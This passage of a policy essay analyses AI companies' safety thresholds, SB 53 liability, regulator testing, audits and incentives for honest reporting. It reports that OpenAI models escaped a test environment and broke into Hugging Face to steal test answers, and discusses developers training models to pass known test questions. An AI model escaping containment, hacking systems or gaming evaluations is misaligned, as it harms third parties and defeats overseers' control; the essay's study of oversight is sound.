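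Keeping two documents lets a company make an ambitious promise in one and one it can keep more easily in the other. Readers may not know which document the state can enforce, and even journalists have had trouble telling. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

### Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

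On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased one. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several experts thought at least one of them had met the Critical cyber threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

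One of two ways a model can meet that threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the attack, but acknowledged that this wording left room for dispute. The flaws the models used might not have been severe enough, and it is unclear whether one attack on one company can show an ability to break into "many" systems.

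The second way is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. This seems to fit the Hugging Face attack better, because it doesn't require many targets or flaws of every severity. The framework lists attacks that use newly discovered flaws as an example of novel operations, and the models had discovered such a flaw. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face wasn't a sufficiently "hardened" target, or that the strategy as a whole wasn't new.

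OpenAI made neither argument to Nolan. It didn't answer specific questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

OpenAI's next statements were about a different model, Astra. When OpenAI took its precautionary step over Astra in August, it said that the model had not taken part in the attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and called it the first model to receive that designation, which means that it had not designated either of the July models as Critical.

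When OpenAI explained the Astra decision, it described the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This summary omits the phrase "of all severity levels". OpenAI may only have been simplifying for general readers, but the omission shows how much can depend on a phrase a company can easily leave out.

The pledge to halt is also less demanding than it appears, because it lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI decides what that standard is. However, the framework separately requires adequate safeguards during development. In August, OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, along with some other training, but didn't stop all development of the model.

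The July attack also weakened OpenAI's answer from February. OpenAI had said that misalignment safeguards were necessary when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. This promise was narrower than critics wanted, but it was easier to hold the company to. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High, and the models in the attack reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

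### Why precision can be expensive

Liability would favor vague wording if breaches of vague promises were harder to prove. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 10% chance of breaking a promise, and that the state can prove 80% of breaches if the promise is precise but only 20% if it is vague. With a fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $80,000 for the precise promise and $20,000 for the vague one. A large AI company would be unlikely to rewrite its framework to save $60,000.

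But if losing a case also costs the company $50 million in lost customers and legal expenses, the expected losses are about $4.1 million for the precise promise and $1 million for the vague one. The company's lawyers then have a much better reason to prefer the vague promise. As in the cost model, the company could also make the precise promise less demanding. If that reduced the chance of a breach from 10% to 2.5%, the precise promise would cost no more than the vague one.

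The best evidence comes from the earnings forecasts that companies give investors. In *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (2002), Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough compared forecasts by managers in the United States with those by managers in Canada, where shareholders were less likely to sue. The Canadian managers forecast earnings more often, further ahead and more precisely. A precise forecast might give a single figure for earnings per share, while a less precise one might give a range or say only that earnings will rise.

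Because the two countries differ in other ways, a change in law within the United States is a useful check. In 1995, Congress protected companies from many lawsuits over forward-looking statements. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) covers 523 technology and drug companies. More of them published forecasts in the year after the change, and the increase was larger for companies with a higher risk of being sued. This is evidence that liability had discouraged forecasts, though it is weaker evidence about how precise they were.

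Liability can also encourage companies to reveal bad news. Baginski and colleagues found that American managers, unlike Canadian ones, were relatively more likely to issue forecasts when earnings were falling, perhaps because shareholders sue over losses they weren't warned about. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to announce early that a model may have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's announcement to investors that it had met its AI research threshold may be an example.

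Investors find out within months whether an earnings forecast was right, and thousands of them can sue together, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53. Companies should therefore feel less pressure to be vague about safety thresholds under SB 53 than about earnings. But a manager who is worried about lawsuits can stop publishing forecasts. A large AI developer has to publish a framework, so vague wording is one of the few ways it can reduce its legal risk.

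### Vague promises can end up in court too

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on broad assurances that OpenAI had given the public. It alleges that the company claimed to test experimental models under strict control and constant oversight while missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

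The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53. Politico had reported that the July attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules then in force, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, but only for a narrow set of serious incidents.

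Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to order better monitoring and more secure testing, and is seeking $2,500 per violation. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total would depend on how many violations a court counted. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

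The suit makes it harder to argue that a company can protect itself by avoiding numbers, since OpenAI may have to defend the non-numeric promise of "constant oversight" in court. A company also can't assume that a promise is legally harmless because it appears in a voluntary document. But the state sued after an attack that lasted about two and a half days and affected another company. It would have had much more trouble suing over the phrase "acceptable levels" before anything went wrong, which is when a safety threshold is supposed to be useful.

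## Which rules make a convenient threshold less attractive?

A law can encourage developers to act before anything goes wrong by reducing what they gain from a lax threshold, an easy test or a late admission. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to do this, most of which require a capable regulator.

### Who should choose the number?

If a regulator sets the threshold, a developer cannot choose a lax one. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk society should accept, and Norway's long experience with self-set limits supports this view. But a regulator may not know enough to choose well. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about who is trying to build weapons and where society is vulnerable.

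A standards body could at least stop companies from choosing their own metrics. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes replacing companies' differing capability thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the component abilities a model needs before it can do something highly dangerous. A body such as the International Organization for Standardization would develop the list, and companies would adopt it by reference. A company then couldn't pick a measure on which its models look safe, and outsiders could compare companies directly. Pistillo cites the British government's advice that thresholds should be specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them.

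Standards bodies work by consensus, which is slow and lets companies influence the result. Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could reach a preliminary agreement first. That would be quicker, but the companies with the most to lose from a strict measure would write the first draft. A shared metric also doesn't determine where companies set their thresholds, because two companies could use the same list and act at different points on it.

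The simplest option is to let the company choose its threshold but require it to defend the choice. Pistillo and Koessler et al. both suggest using safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. This makes a lax threshold harder to defend, as long as somebody can reject a bad argument. Under California's SB 53, the justification a developer publishes for changing its framework does not need anyone's approval.

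### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold in three steps. First, someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, they use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards.

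Suppose a regulator decides that a new AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Intelligence agencies estimate that 20 groups a year would seriously attempt such an attack, and that each would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 1 in 5,000, so the model may raise each group's chance by at most half. The capability threshold is the amount of help that would raise it by half. The developer could try to estimate that amount from trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the work. If safeguards stop nine groups in ten from getting any help, the model could make the others six times as likely to succeed and still meet the limit.

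The result depends heavily on the estimate of 20 groups. With 200 groups, the AI model could raise each group's chance by only 5%. A developer that supplied this estimate could greatly loosen its capability threshold without changing the official risk limit. Governments also have better information about attackers, so it makes sense for the regulator to supply the estimate.

A developer could also exploit how the regulator defines the risk. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, because each scenario is only part of the total. The American regulator used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches (debris, toxic gas and blast). It later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same as the three added together. If an AI developer applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 separately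 to five kinds of attack, it could accept a total risk of 5 in 10,000. A limit that counts only harm within 12 months would miss a weapon that takes several years to build.

This method can loosen thresholds as well as tighten them. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and pay less attention to how likely that is, so some existing thresholds might be stricter than necessary. Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without strictly determining them. That is sensible, but it gives a developer room to explain away an inconvenient estimate.

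### Should a developer know what is on the test?

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studied whether teachers should tell students exactly what an exam will cover. The 2004 working paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, illustrates the question with speeding drivers. If a city has many police officers, it should keep their locations secret, because drivers will then slow down everywhere. If it has very few and keeps their locations secret, drivers will take the small risk of a fine and speed everywhere, so it should announce where the officers are to make drivers slow down at least there.

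In the model, G officers patrol Z miles of road, one mile each. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of K if caught. When the locations are secret, the expected fine per mile is K × G/Z, and the driver speeds everywhere if this is less than V. When the city announces the locations, the driver obeys the law on the G patrolled miles if K is greater than V. Announcing therefore deters more speeding when K × G/Z < V < K.

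The same reasoning applies to a regulator that worries about 100 dangers from an AI model but can test for only 10. Suppose the developer loses 50 for each tested danger it hasn't guarded against. If it doesn't know which 10 the regulator will test for, its expected loss from ignoring any one danger is 5.

| Cost of guarding against one danger | Dangers guarded against if tests are secret | If the regulator announces the 10 |
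|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

When guarding against a danger costs 20, the regulator can do better than either extreme by announcing a shortlist of 24 dangers and testing 10 of them. The expected loss from leaving a listed danger unguarded is then about 20.8, slightly more than the cost of guarding against it, so the developer guards against all 24. Lazear's working paper allows for such intermediate policies and gives a real example. For the July 4 weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80, without saying exactly where.

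The regulator would have to run more than 40 tests or raise the penalty above 200 to make complete secrecy work at a cost of 20. Secret tests therefore suit a regulator with plenty of staff or severe penalties. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is probably too small to make a large developer prepare for tests it may never face. The power to block a release would be much more effective.

Lazear's model also suggests testing developers differently depending on their experience. Teachers tell young children exactly which words will be on a spelling test, but may tell graduate students only the general subject of an exam, because graduate students find studying easier. Likewise, a regulator could give unpredictable tests to a developer with an experienced safety team, while a developer that is just starting might do more if the regulator gave it a short list of essentials.

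A regulator that announces which dangers it will test should probably still keep the test questions secret. Otherwise, a developer could train its model to refuse those questions but leave it willing to answer others about the same danger.

### When uncertainty balances a company's efforts

A developer may also know better than its regulator which safeguards are easy to implement, and concentrate on those. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model this with a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier. They mention American law schools, whose rankings used a published formula. Some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures.

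Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between biological and cyber safeguards, and the regulator will grade only one of them. If the developer knows it will be biology, it puts all 10 units there. If the regulator will toss a coin to decide, a developer that puts everything into biology scores either 10 or 0, while one that splits its effort evenly is certain to score 5. The average is 5 either way, so a developer that dislikes risk prefers the even split. It may still prefer to split its effort if cyber safeguards take somewhat more effort.

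But uncertainty is itself a burden. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme does better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. The second condition matters for AI because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little reason to fear an unpredictable $1 million fine, though it might hedge carefully if its next release depended on the result.

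### Rules, standards and fair warning

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive safely. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule as intended if they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

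Suppose a rule costs $5 million to research and write, plus $100,000 each time a regulator applies it. A standard costs $500,000 to write but $600,000 per use. The two cost the same at nine uses, and the rule is cheaper after that. Since there are only a few frontier developers, a detailed rule about biology tests might become outdated before regulators had applied it to nine models. A compute threshold is much easier to write, so it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last long.

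Standards are harder to game, because a company can't stop just short of a line it can't locate. Ederer and colleagues cite arguments that vague standards reduce gaming of tax rules and encourage companies to honor the spirit of a contract. But a regulator that decides afterward what a standard meant can treat a company unfairly. In a commentary, the legal research institute LawAI criticizes the Commerce Department for imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable model under hastily chosen and legally questionable authority, without giving the company due process. LawAI considers this a serious problem even if the controls were justified.

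A regulator could keep its test questions secret and avoid this unfairness by publishing the dangers it cares about, the general level of ability that triggers a duty and how to appeal. Students taking an exam similarly know the syllabus and the pass mark without knowing the questions.

Rules could also let developers give their exact thresholds to the regulator alone and publish only the principles behind them. This would protect commercial secrets and avoid telling would-be attackers where a company's monitoring starts. The EU has a similar arrangement, in which companies submit their full frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries.

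The main drawback is the loss of public criticism. In the cost model described earlier, only criticism moved the developer from the lax threshold to the middle one, so the regulator would have to apply that pressure instead. Norway's regulator did not do so for more than 20 years. One remedy would be to publish the range of thresholds without naming companies. A developer would then know if it had the laxest threshold in the industry, and journalists could ask the regulator why it had accepted that threshold.

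### Splitting the jump

Legislators can weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold by introducing its duties gradually. Suppose a law instead imposes duties costing $12 million all at once when a developer reaches 100 units of training compute, and each unit a developer gives up loses it $1 million because its model is weaker. A developer planning to use 108 units gains $4 million by stopping just under 100, because it avoids $12 million in duties and loses $8 million from the weaker model.

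Now suppose the law splits the duties into three parts costing $4 million each, which begin at 100, 110 and 120 units.

| Planned compute | One $12 million step at 100 | Three $4 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 103 units | Stops under 100 and gains $9 million | Stops under 100 and gains $1 million |
| 108 units | Stops under 100 and gains $4 million | Uses 108 and pays $4 million |
| 111 units | Stops under 100 and gains $1 million | Stops under 110 and gains $3 million |
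| 115 units | Uses 115 and pays $12 million | Uses 115 and pays $8 million |

Some avoidance remains with the smaller steps, and developers have two new places to bunch. But no developer would now give up more than 4 units of compute, compared with 12 before. If developers' plans are spread evenly, the total compute they give up falls by two-thirds. More importantly, a developer planning 108 units now takes on some duties instead of none.

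The drawback is weaker protection between the steps. The developer that uses 115 units has only two-thirds of the duties it had under the single threshold. The law could avoid this by setting the steps at 80, 90 and 100, but that would impose costs on smaller developers.

A sliding scale could remove the jumps. If the cost of the duties rose by $600,000 for each unit between 100 and 120, an extra unit would always be worth more to the developer than it cost in duties, so nobody would gain by stopping early. This could work for audit hours, the number of outside testers or the length of a waiting period before release. It is less suitable for security against theft, because half a security system may give almost no protection. A sliding scale also needs a quantity that people can measure finely, and they can't measure "meaningful uplift" that precisely.

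For capability thresholds, smaller steps should mainly make it easier for a developer to admit that a model has crossed one. Koessler and colleagues describe several mild responses that a first threshold could trigger, such as notifying the board or the regulator, or running more thorough tests. A developer has little reason to deny a crossing that leads only to more testing. But more tiers also mean more boundaries to argue about, and a company could spend months disputing which of two adjacent tiers a model belongs in.

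### Tightening on a schedule

A law could also set a date on which a threshold becomes stricter, so that companies couldn't keep the old one by doing nothing. Aven and colleagues considered this as one option for Norway's offshore limits. If a limit on the fatal accident rate had started at 10 and fallen by 11% a year, it would have reached about 1 after 20 years, roughly matching the actual improvement in safety.

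A schedule for tightening limits should depend on the date or on results across the industry, not on each company's own results. If a company that improves its safeguards automatically gets a stricter limit the next year, it has a reason to improve slowly. Announcing the schedule in advance gives companies time to prepare, but some may use that time to release a model before the stricter limit begins.

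It is hard to choose how fast an AI compute threshold should change, and regulators need to decide what the threshold is for before they schedule any changes. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year to cover models of the same ability. Regulators who only want to cover the most advanced models would instead raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

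### Who decides that a model has crossed?

Even a strict threshold has little effect if the developer can avoid detecting a crossing. In the cost model, an easy test saves the developer 100 in safeguards each time it misses a crossing. If outside reviewers discover half of the missed crossings, each discovery has to cost the developer more than 200 to make the easy test a bad choice. The penalty can be smaller if reviews are more frequent, because reviewers then discover more of the missed crossings.

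The most developed examples of outside review come from METR's work on Anthropic. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they thought its evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

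Under the terms of that review, Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or blocked its publication, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the company's internal risk report. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made only minor changes after its comments, none of which altered their conclusions. The published review was critical, which is somewhat reassuring, but if developers can veto reviews, the public may never learn about the most critical ones.

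METR had better terms for its November review of the risk from automated research, in which it found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold. METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but it couldn't stop METR from telling readers that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

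Such reviewers still depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic had invited METR in. METR takes no payment for its work but receives free access to models from the companies it works with, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. A developer that dislikes a review could decline to invite the reviewers back, and no US law appears to prevent this.

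In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six embedded researchers can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He would judge the program by whether the number of reviewers grows as the models become more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent.

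### Private auditors or government evaluators?

As introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* says their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, called for audits twice a year by licensed private organizations.

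Supporters of private auditing think it can adapt faster than legislation. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also make them more lenient if developers choose and pay their own verifiers. It would help if the government could revoke a verifier's license and if the regulator assigned each company its verifier. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes is harder, because it may take years for a catastrophe to show that a verifier wrongly cleared a model, and one may never happen.

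Other bills would use government evaluators. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory Department of Energy testing before release for developers whose systems cross a compute threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The 2026 SAFE AI Act draft would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. Those evaluators could notice an easy test or a convenient change of method much more easily than someone who reads the final report.

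The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposed framework, notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. But it warns that requiring models to pass an assessment before release works only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If the agency falls behind, it must either delay models that may be safe or approve some that it hasn't examined properly. With so few companies to cover, government evaluators seem the better choice for deciding whether a model can be released, and private organizations could still supply specialized tests.

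### Candor without automatic penalties

A developer might describe its risks more honestly if the description didn't automatically trigger a pause or an expensive safeguard. Anthropic partly adopted this idea in version 3.0 of its policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company's regular risk reports are meant to be fully candid, even about dangers its models add little to because competitors' models also pose them.

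Mowshowitz objects that the result is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and that readers have to trust a company that can change the plan at any time. Nathan Calvin of Encode also criticized Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied to Calvin, defending the change as necessary for flexibility, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei also listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, such as delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models from February until June. Those steps are evidence that a company can act responsibly without an automatic rule, but they don't establish what it will do next time.

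The objection is serious because, under the cost model, a developer loses nothing by setting a strict threshold if crossing it triggers no safeguards. The developer could set one and honestly report every crossing, but nobody would be safer unless someone acted on the reports.

A better approach is to fine developers for hiding a crossing instead of for each crossing where safeguards are late. Fines for late safeguards encourage a developer to set a lax threshold, as in the earlier example, but a developer that reports honestly never pays a fine for hiding. Under a fine for hiding crossings, the developer in that example would go back to choosing the middle threshold. SB 53 penalizes misleading statements, but it also penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, so it encourages both honest reporting and lax thresholds.

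A rule could let someone other than the developer decide what happens after a model crosses a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a crossing could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. The report wouldn't automatically lead to a pause, but the company couldn't simply publish it and carry on. The people who write the report would still be under some pressure to hide a crossing, since they may expect the regulator to block the release. The penalty for hiding one therefore has to be large enough, and discovery likely enough, that the company would rather report it and face the regulator's decision.
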